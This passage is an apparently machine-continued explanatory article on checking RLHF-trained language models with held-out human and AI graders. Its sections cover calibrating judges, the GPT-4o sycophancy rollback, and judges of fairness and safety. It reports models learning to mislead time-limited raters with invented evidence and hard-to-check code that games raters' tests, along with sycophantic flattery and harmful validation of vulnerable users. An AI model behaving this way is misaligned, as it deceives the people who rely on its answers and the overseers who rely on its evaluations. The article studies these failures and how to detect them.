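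The project also tried to fix the mismatch that Ziegler and colleagues had found between workers and researchers. The team trained its labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than researchers agreed with each other (73%). Such training improves the labels but makes labelers less independent of the researchers. If the researchers had a mistaken idea of a good summary, well-trained labelers would reproduce it.

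Different groups of raters can therefore expose different errors.

| Who rates the trained policy | Errors they can expose | Errors they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The people whose choices trained the reward model | The reward model mispredicts their choices | Their own tastes and shortcuts |
| New people with the same instructions and time limit | Tastes peculiar to the original raters | Faulty instructions, and errors that take longer to find |
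| New people with a new standard, more time and relevant expertise | Faulty instructions and many hidden errors | Mistakes that even careful experts make |

### Answers that convince without being right

The main objection to human raters is that training may teach a policy to persuade them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using tasks with known answers. Fresh raters graded a model's answers from before and after its training, and the researchers checked their verdicts against the known answers.

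One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two options and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and showed them the passage, the question and the model's argument. The readers had three minutes to decide which option was right, though reading the whole passage at an ordinary speed would take about 15. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had worked without a time limit.

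The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could write tests and run the code. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's own tests, about 34 on average.

Wen and colleagues trained two question-answering policies, one with a reward model that imitated people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbot answers. In a pilot study for the programming task, raters usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. Raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the original model or the trained one, and no rater saw the same question twice.

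| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in share of answers approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings, so nearly all of the added approval was undeserved. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the before and after figures are for the same questions. The increases of 24.1 points on QuALITY, with the task-specific reward model, and 18.3 points on APPS are the study's headline results. With that reward model, the raters' final error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

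The raters tried at least as hard when judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes on questions from either model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). But the trained question-answering models produced more plausible invented evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model's code was harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, and many of its incorrect programs passed all of those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

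Policies that Wen and colleagues trained on the correct answers misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause. The raters had produced none of the training data, and in the question-answering task they could consult the passage, which the reward models did not have. The policies trained on flawed rewards still misled them, perhaps because in three minutes they could judge little except how convincing the argument sounded.

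### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll make the most detailed challenge in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the study's code and found that neither question-answering reward model ever saw the passage. Without the passage, a reward model can judge whether an argument sounds plausible but not whether it is true. The code also cut the passages to 482 tokens during the policy's training. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. When they repeated the training, their policies picked the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

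They then corrected the setting with the general reward model, one of the three. They gave the full passages to both the policy and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy's had stayed near 50%. When they removed the missing text again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it can't be the only reason the original policy exploited its reward.

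For programming, the training code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to check. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real raters can't check everything. But the original paper didn't mention this and presented its training as standard practice.

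Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they think the reported effects are probably inflated. Given their correction, Wen's figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary training produces misleading models. But they didn't repeat the human study, and the ratings from that study still show that fresh raters can approve more of a policy's wrong answers after training. This finding matters more for a held-out test, because a developer may not know that their reward model is flawed.

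*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines the same risk with different measures. It reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with technically true statements). An evaluation that measured only satisfaction would have shown a clear improvement.

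### More time, expertise or tools

Wen and colleagues didn't vary their raters' time or skill, but the way they established the correct answers gives some idea of what more effort could achieve. People without a time limit had determined the answers to the QuALITY questions, and the full set of tests caught faulty programs that had passed the raters' three to five tests. A held-out panel with an hour per answer would presumably have approved far fewer mistakes, but it would have cost about 20 times as much per QuALITY answer and so could have graded only a small sample.

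Better information may help raters even without more time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people reviewing AI agents' requests approved 55.0% of the unsafe ones with a conventional prompt but 24.2% with fuller, better organized information. An AI critic could also help by pointing raters to a doubtful quotation or a missing test. But the critic may make the same mistakes as the policy, and in Kenton's debate experiments critics learned to quibble and, with a weaker judge, to invent quotations.

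When raters grade values, the kind of effort that helps depends on the error. If the rent control answer quotes a study that doesn't exist, a rater with a search engine can catch that in ten minutes. If it leaves out the best argument against rent control, a housing economist may notice at once, while a layperson could read it for an hour and find nothing wrong. And if raters disagree about whether equal space for both sides is fair, more time may only make them surer of their own views. That problem is especially hard to avoid when grading political even-handedness. Stiennon and colleagues argue that where people disagree about correct behavior, researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard, and people from the affected groups should help define what is correct.

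### Calibrating a judge with a small human sample

A small sample of careful human ratings can correct the scores of an AI judge that rates every answer. In the method described in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), people label a random sample of the answers the judge has scored. A curve then converts each of the judge's scores into the average human label at that score, and it can never fall as the judge's score rises. Averaging the converted scores over all the answers estimates the average label people would have given. The curve can also account for an answer's length, which helps if the judge favors long answers.

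Suppose the judge gives half of the starting policy's answers a 6 and half a 9. People call 40% of the 6s and 80% of the 9s fair, so the calibrated average is 0.60. After training, every answer contains "both sides have a point" and gets a 9, so the calibrated average rises to 0.80. But people call only 30% of the new answers fair. The calibration curve was accurate for the old 9s, most of which got that score for a balanced summary, but it overestimates how many of the new answers people would call fair.

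Each new policy therefore needs a check of its own, even if the prompts and the judge haven't changed. The check relies on an identity:

true average − calibrated average = average of (human label − calibrated score)

In the example, both sides equal 0.30 − 0.80, or −0.50. Finding the true average would require labeling every answer, but a random sample is enough to estimate the right-hand side. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each new policy. With yes-or-no labels, the estimate is typically within about 0.14 of the true average for 50 labels and within about 0.07 for 200. Either sample size is enough to detect an error of 0.50, but an error of 0.05 could easily go unnoticed. If the average difference is clearly not zero, researchers should recalibrate on the new policy's answers or stop reporting absolute scores for it.

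Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts and five policies. They fitted the curve on answers from a Llama model and found that it still worked for three others: the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, and a larger Llama model. It failed for a policy told to give unhelpful, confusing answers, overestimating its score by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the labels came from GPT-5, and the judge was the much cheaper GPT-4.1 nano. The results show that a small sample can correct one model's scores toward another's, but not how well the method works with human labels. None of the five policies had been trained against the judge, so the experiment also doesn't measure how quickly reinforcement learning would make a calibration out of date.

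Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE, an automatic measure, agreed less with human judgment as policies improved. ROUGE scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained without reinforcement learning, but only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on summaries from the policy trained with it.

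A calibration can also go wrong when a policy really improves. Suppose a judge passes 90% of fair answers and fails 90% of unfair ones, and half of the starting policy's answers are fair. Then 90% of the answers it passes are fair, as are 10% of those it fails. If training raises the true share of fair answers to 90%, the judge will pass 82% of them, and the old calibration gives

0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.76

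The estimate is 14 points too low, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed and the policy hasn't exploited the judge. The formula from Lee and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses the error rates directly. Landesberg and Narayan found the same trade-off when they compared their method with Lee's. Theirs was considerably more precise when the calibration sample and the test had the same share of good answers, but when the shares differed, it was off by as much as 0.14, while Lee's had almost no bias. Neither method is reliable if training changes the judge's error rates.

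Passing the check shows only that the judge's ratings are accurate on average. If the judge overrates answers about vaccines and underrates answers about rent control by the same amount, the errors cancel out. Calibration also reproduces any mistakes in the human labels. Calibrating a judge to Wen's three-minute raters would have taught it to predict their approval, even of wrong answers.

### Users and expert testers disagree about GPT-4o

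In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model widely used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model passed its tests.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and the company didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of each change.

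Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which generally looked good, and an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the model. Some of the company's expert testers, who knew the Model Spec well and had spent considerable time with the model, said its behavior felt slightly off. They didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

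The users in the A/B test were fresh raters only in that they were trying a new model. They judged it in much the same way as the users whose ratings had helped train it, by their immediate reaction to a conversation. If people enjoy agreement, both groups will reward it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement on the episode, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The expert testers applied a different standard, closer to the written one, which probably made them more useful as a held-out grader than a larger number of users would have been.

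Their warning was vague, though, and OpenAI doesn't say in its account how often similar warnings had been false alarms. The problem became clear only after the full release, when two days of monitoring, including feedback from many more users, showed that the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over concerns about behavior, even when user metrics look good.

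## Rescoring honesty, fairness and adherence to written principles

A test for a named value, like the sycophancy tests that OpenAI added after the GPT-4o episode, also needs a grader, and that grader may apply its own version of the value. Most of the detailed work on held-out graders concerns medicine, science and mathematics. Fewer studies rescore models on honesty, fairness or a written set of principles, and those studies are less complete.

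### Even-handedness under three graders

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the closest real case to the invented example of the company that wants an even-handed model. Anthropic writes down character traits and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers closer to them. One trait is that the model tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

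The company tested for the result with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in a pair make similar requests from opposing political sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the two answers together. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. This design suits a value without an answer key because the grader can compare the two answers with each other instead of with an ideal answer.

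Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Sonnet graded the answers, including its own, so Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 regrade a sample with the same rubric. Sonnet agreed with Opus on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human raters in a similar evaluation agreed only 85% of the time.

Agreement of 92% is less impressive when nearly everything passes. The six models' scores average about 90%, and two graders that each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree on 82% of them. After the correction for chance that Goel and colleagues used, Sonnet's agreement is about 0.56 with GPT-5 and about 0.67 with Opus. These figures are rough, because GPT-5 may have passed a different share. The human figure can't be corrected without knowing how many pairs the people passed, so it's hard to say how much more consistent the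 models were. Models can also be consistent because they make the same mistakes.

Anthropic also compared the graders' overall scores for each model. The correlation between the two Claude graders' even-handedness scores was above 0.99, while the correlation between Sonnet's and GPT-5's was 0.86. With six models, the usual formula puts the margin of error for the 0.86 figure at about 0.2 to 0.98, and a single outlier such as Llama 4 can account for most of a correlation that size.

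The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* is more informative than any of these numbers because it describes how two graders disagreed. GPT-5 and Sonnet differed most over Llama 4, so staff read its answers. They found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Such an answer might say only that the issue is complex and that people see it differently. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one argued its side with noticeably better evidence. Sonnet failed these pairs. Both graders used the same rubric but weighted its parts differently.

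An answer that only says an issue is complex is very close to "both sides have a point". If a company had trained a policy with a judge that rewards that phrase and then checked it with GPT-5, the check might well have missed the problem. Some of the disagreement may also come from a difference in strictness, because Anthropic couldn't set the two graders to exactly the same threshold. It took Sonnet's grades from the probabilities Sonnet assigned to each verdict, but had only written verdicts from GPT-5.

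The evaluation doesn't show what the trait training achieved. Anthropic gives no scores from before the training and doesn't say who or what graded the answers during it. If the training grader was an earlier Claude model, then Sonnet and Opus are related to it, and GPT-5 is the only unrelated grader. The Claude models also ran with the standing instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, which include instructions to be even-handed, so their scores combine the effects of instructions and training. To isolate the effect of the training, Anthropic would have to remove the instructions and have both the training grader and GPT-5 score the model before and after training.

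### Flattery with and without a request for the truth

Sycophancy is easier to measure, because researchers can have a user say something false and see whether the model goes along with it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses several tests of this kind. In one, the user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet. A text search checks whether the answer repeats the error without correcting it, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's taste. The test includes only poems that the model could attribute correctly when asked, which rules out ignorance as the reason for a repeated error.

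They used these tests to examine the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2. For each prompt, they sampled up to 32 answers from an older model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. They then repeated the selection with a short exchange added before the conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them.

Without that exchange, the reward model consistently chose more sycophantic answers, but the answers it chose still repeated users' mistakes less often than unselected answers did. In the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model, the policy repeated users' mistakes more often as training went on. What a policy learns therefore depends on the optimization method and the choice of prompts as well as the grader's preferences.

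The reward model with the added exchange is the same network applying a different standard, so it isn't a held-out grader in the usual sense. Because the network is the same, the difference in results can't come from ability. It shows that the reward model could detect more flattery than its ordinary scores penalized.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model prompted to be sycophantic write 4,096 answers to each. For the hardest misconceptions, the answer the ordinary reward model scored highest was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect grader that always scored truthful answers above sycophantic ones would have reduced this to about 25%. Adding an exchange that asked for the truth helped somewhat, but the reward model still did much worse than the perfect grader. Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred a helpful correction to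 a persuasive falsehood, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

### What the model was like before

A finished model may flatter users for reasons unrelated to its grader. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models, using three benchmarks. The models first learned to imitate example answers, then trained on preferences between answers. After the imitation stage, they were already about as sycophantic on average as the finished models.

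Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In Tülu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, it raised the rate of agreement with users' stated opinions from 84.8% to 92.0%, but reduced how often the model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, from 50.9% to 45.1%. Someone who tested only the finished model could easily have blamed preference training for both behaviors.

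These results don't rule out graders as a cause in general, because the three models learned from fixed pairs of answers, which gives a policy less opportunity to find a grader's weaknesses than reinforcement learning does. The results do show why a study of value overfitting needs a score from just before the policy starts training on its grader.

### Training on one standard and testing on another

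In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) recorded a separate grader's scores throughout reinforcement learning. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using gpt-oss-120b as the training judge. Claude Opus wrote the judge's rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Each value also had a rubric that rewarded its opposite. None of the rubrics for the 20 values mentioned sycophancy.

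At checkpoints, another grader measured inappropriate agreement, where the model endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. This grader had labels showing whether each user's claim was valid, so it didn't penalize the model for agreeing with users who were right. The table gives the average difference between policies trained on a value and those trained on its opposite.

| Training step | Extra inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
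|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

By step 250, the difference had the same sign for all 20 values. At the end of training, the policies trained on the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for policies trained on the opposite values and 37.9% for a policy trained with a neutral judge.

The fault here lies in the written standard, so this isn't value overfitting as defined earlier. The largest difference, 6 points, came from supportiveness, whose rubric told the judge to reward answers that "validate their views" and penalize those that challenge the user. Any competent judge with the same rubric would have pushed the policy in the same direction. Subtracting one grader's score from the other's also makes no sense, because one measures supportiveness and the other measures misplaced agreement. The researchers had also picked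 these 20 values because judges who prioritized them seemed likely to prefer sycophantic answers. When they repeated the experiment with 20 random values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

The choice of grader affected the measured rate of sycophancy more than the training did. In a separate part of the study, three AI graders scored the same 28,402 answers and flagged 42.1%, 32.2% and 30.6% of them as inappropriate agreement. Chance-corrected agreement between pairs of graders ranged from 0.39 to 0.52. The largest difference in flagging rates, 11.5 points, is about four times the effect of 1,000 training steps. The training result still holds because the same grading procedure scored both sets of policies, so a constant difference in strictness cancels out. But changing graders between checkpoints could have exaggerated the measured effect or reversed it.

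The grading procedure had looked very reliable in a smaller check, where it matched the majority label from three of the paper's authors on 275 of 299 answers. Those authors had discussed their disagreements before settling on their labels, which probably made the labels more consistent than a stranger's would be.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tracked 11 models with a judge from a different family. A Llama model played the users and rewarded each answer by how satisfied the user would be. Half of these simulated users were easy to please in harmful ways, and the other half wanted sound advice. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, separately rated how far the answers encouraged harmful behavior or, on political questions, how far they sided with the user's ideology.

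In one example, an aspiring fashion model asks whether to start smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot replies, "I think you'd be a fool not to try". A stressed new parent who asks about smoking gets healthier suggestions. The main measure is the difference in harm between the two groups of users, so any strictness that GPT-4.1-mini applies equally to both cancels out. As in the experiment on o3's promises, a model with a settled value should behave much the same when only its audience changes.

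Larger models exploited the vulnerable users less when acting as a therapist, but more when giving general advice or discussing politics. In the therapy setting, the most highly rewarded answers included both harmful and safe ones, so a high satisfaction score wasn't enough to tell which strategy a model had learned. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no increase in harm during the first half of training and then a sharp rise, so it would have passed a held-out test at the halfway point.

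Here too, the training judge and the held-out judge graded different things. The simulated users rated their satisfaction, not harm or neutrality, so the experiment shows what happens when developers reward satisfaction and hope the policy will also learn a value. It doesn't show whether a policy trained by one judge of neutrality would satisfy others.

### Models trained on written principles

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, tested a model on the same principles it had trained on. They deliberately chose twelve unusual ones, including "Avoid anthropocentrism" and a requirement to mention a historical parallel from a non-Western context. With the principles in its context, GPT-4.1-mini answered prompts, scored its answers from 1 to 5 on each principle, and revised any answer that scored below 3 on any principle. The researchers then fine-tuned the same model on 1,664 revised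 answers.

The policy graded its own answers during training, and GPT-4.1, a larger model from the same family, graded them for the test. Without the principles in its prompt, the policy's average rating rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5. To check the GPT-4.1 judge, fifty people recruited online also rated answers. On whether an answer violated one of the twelve principles, the judge agreed with people 81% of the time, and people agreed with each other 80% of the time. This makes the judge about as good as another person, but it doesn't show whether people would also see the improvement.

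The size of the jump is less surprising given that the original model was not told to include a non-Western parallel. When the prompt listed the principles, that model scored about 4.55 without any fine-tuning. Training seems mainly to have taught it to follow the principles without seeing them in the prompt.

Bell and colleagues also found that when a fine-tuned model went back through the process of scoring and revising its own answers, the results could be worse than with the ordinary model. They suggest that the fine-tuned model had learned what a compliant answer looks like, down to mentioning principles by name, and so missed answers that didn't comply in substance when it checked its own work. If so, a GPT-4.1 judge might miss some of them too. A judge from another model family would be a useful check, as would a historian's opinion of the parallels.

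The effect depended heavily on the training method. Fine-tuning with DPO on 1,364 pairs of original and revised answers raised the score only from 1.68 to 1.70. In their work on preference leakage, Li and colleagues similarly found that imitation passed on far more of a judge's style than DPO did.

*Open Character Training* (2025) wrote constitutions for 11 personas by hand, trained three small open models with DPO, and then fine-tuned them on synthetic text in which the models reflect on themselves. Neither stage produces a running score from a training grader, so there is no proxy score to compare with a held-out one. Instead of overfitting to a grader, a model trained this way might copy the style of whatever wrote its training data.

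At the leading companies, AI judges often apply the written principles during training. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, mention Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment as two methods that use such principles to directly shape the training signal. They tested five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec, using scenarios that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

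Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 each read the full specification and judged whether the answers complied. One of these judges, o3, was also among the models being tested. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time, and chance-corrected agreement among all three was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from judges interpreting the same principles differently.

When judges are this divided, the result can depend on how their verdicts are combined. In the scenarios where the five OpenAI models' answers differed most, all five failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote and 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to the document, which sometimes contradicts itself or leaves a principle open to interpretation. That explanation is more plausible than five separate cases of overfitting, although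 the models came from one company and may have been trained with similar graders.

None of these studies follows a policy through training with two graders scoring it on the same value.

| What the study tested | Who graded training | Who graded the test | Scores over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness in Claude | Not disclosed | Two Claude models and GPT-5 | None |
| Sycophancy in Claude 2 | Claude 2's reward model | Tests based on known facts, among others | Throughout |
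| Sycophancy after training on 20 values | gpt-oss-120b, scoring other values | A separate grader with labels for valid claims | Throughout |
| Harm and political neutrality in 11 models | A Llama model, scoring user satisfaction | GPT-4.1-mini | Throughout |
| Twelve unusual principles | The policy itself | GPT-4.1 | Before and after |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Not stated | Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | None |

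The missing experiment is not technically difficult. Mahmoud and colleagues regraded a policy against medical rubrics every 25 training steps, and the same design would work with a rubric for even-handedness. Finding judges that will apply that rubric is harder.

### Judges that keep their own definition

A written standard helps a held-out judge only if the judge follows it. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges altered definitions of an unsafe request. One definition classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed even neutral questions about sensitive topics, such as where to find resources on self-harm, as unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, when more than 15% should have changed.

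The judges were also about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one. They were evidently relying on an idea of safety from their own training, which happened to match the standard definition. An ordinary check against human labels would not have revealed this, because the judges would have scored well.

Most of the judges could follow a definition that declared only ball sports unsafe, and they classified everything correctly. The Claude models and a few others kept flagging some dangerous requests that the definition allowed. When Alloula and colleagues replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed any mention of safety, the same altered definitions led the judges to change more than twice as many verdicts as they had with the original labels.

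If judges of fairness behave the same way, two judges from different companies could agree about a policy because both are applying a common notion of fairness instead of the rubric. Their agreement would then be weak evidence of whether the policy meets the company's own standard.

Judges can also react to changes in wording that don't affect meaning. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges decide whether AI agents had acted safely under a written policy, then reworded the policy. Three people had to agree that each rewording kept the meaning. Judges sometimes change their verdict even when they see an identical prompt again, so the researchers measured how often this happened and subtracted that baseline.

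With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, moving the policy's exceptions into a section at the front flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts above the baseline, the share that changed without any rewording. Rearranging the sentences had a slightly larger effect on Gemini 3 Flash, at 10.4%. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after a rewording but 6.8% without one, so the rewording itself accounted for few of those changes.

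Some verdicts changed in easy cases. In one, an agent had correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge called the refusal unsafe every time, then called it safe after the exceptions were moved, although none of them applied. For the four main judges, 18% to 43% of all flips occurred in clear cases like this one, when the policy was reworded without changing its meaning. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, flipped no more often than its baseline on average, so the problem may shrink as judges improve.

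Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so a flip rate of 9% doesn't mean that a policy's score is off by 9 points. The score moves when a wording favors one verdict. For example, listing the conditions for a safe verdict before those for an unsafe one pushed three of the judges toward "safe", although that change also slightly altered the policy's default. In a held-out test, researchers should therefore give both graders the same text, preferably in several wordings, and run each grader more than once on the same answers.

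The two studies seem to conflict, because Weng and colleagues also found that replacing a strict policy with a lenient one flipped 32% to 71% of judges' verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. One likely reason is that a lenient policy changes how much risk to accept but not which things are dangerous, whereas Alloula's definitions contradicted what the judges had learned about danger. Weng's sample also contained many borderline cases, where a small shift is enough to change the verdict. A held-out judge may therefore follow instructions to be stricter about fairness but fail to apply an unfamiliar definition of it.

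### Contested values

Graders can agree closely about a value that is still controversial. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) uses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as its standard. Experts labeled 4,496 chatbot answers by whether they were aligned with the declaration, and their agreement was 0.801 after correction for chance, far higher than the agreement among judges of the Model Spec. AI judges also reproduced the labels well, scoring 89.8% on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

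One question asks whether police should patrol some neighborhoods more heavily based on crime statistics. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini said yes, and the experts marked all three answers as misaligned, arguing that heavier patrols produce more arrests, which then seem to justify the patrols. Many people would accept that argument, but many others would consider the patrols a fair use of evidence. The people who labeled the answers had also written the questions, so their high agreement shows that they applied one interpretation consistently. A policy trained on their labels could get low scores from another careful panel without exploiting anyone's mistakes.

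Larger groups of raters can differ in the same way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at which answers people had preferred in existing collections of comparisons. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, favored the more validating answer by 23.4 points. In a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values, annotators favored the less validating answer to such claims by 2.3 points. The two collections contain different conversations, so the raters may not account for the whole difference. But it suggests that a policy could pass with fresh raters from one source and fail with fresh raters from another.

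Researchers can look for signs that distinguish a contested value from an overfitted model. Suppose that before any training, the company with the even-handed model has both judges score answers that people wrote. It uses these scores to sort the prompts by whether the judges interpret fairness alike, as on rent control, or differently, as on vaccines and autism. The gaps below are invented and use a 100-point scale.

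| | Gap where the interpretations agree | Gap where they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 10 |
| After training, if the policy learned the judge's idea of fairness | 3 | 30 |
| After training, if the policy learned a stock phrase | 22 | 30 |

Only the prompts about rent control distinguish the two policies, because the gap on the vaccine prompts is 30 points for both. On the rent control prompts, a policy that has learned to give each side equal space still satisfies both judges, while one that has learned to say "both sides have a point" on every topic loses points with the second judge. This method would miss a bad habit that appears only on contested topics, and it needs enough prompts of each kind to measure the gaps.

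Another approach, described earlier, is to have unrelated judges apply the training judge's interpretation. Alloula's results suggest that judges may not follow that interpretation if the instructions use a loaded word such as "fair". It might help to define two neutral categories and ask the judge to sort answers by whether each side gets the same number of developed arguments. None of these studies tried this with political answers, but it differs only slightly from the numbered labels that worked for safety.

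Some disagreements are easy to fix. GPT-5 passed answers that never did what the user asked, possibly because the rubric didn't state that such answers fail. Adding that line and regrading would show whether the two graders still differ. If they do, and the text supports either grader's verdicts, then a single score for even-handedness doesn't show which of two standards was used. The company should report a score for each standard and say which one it trained the model to meet.
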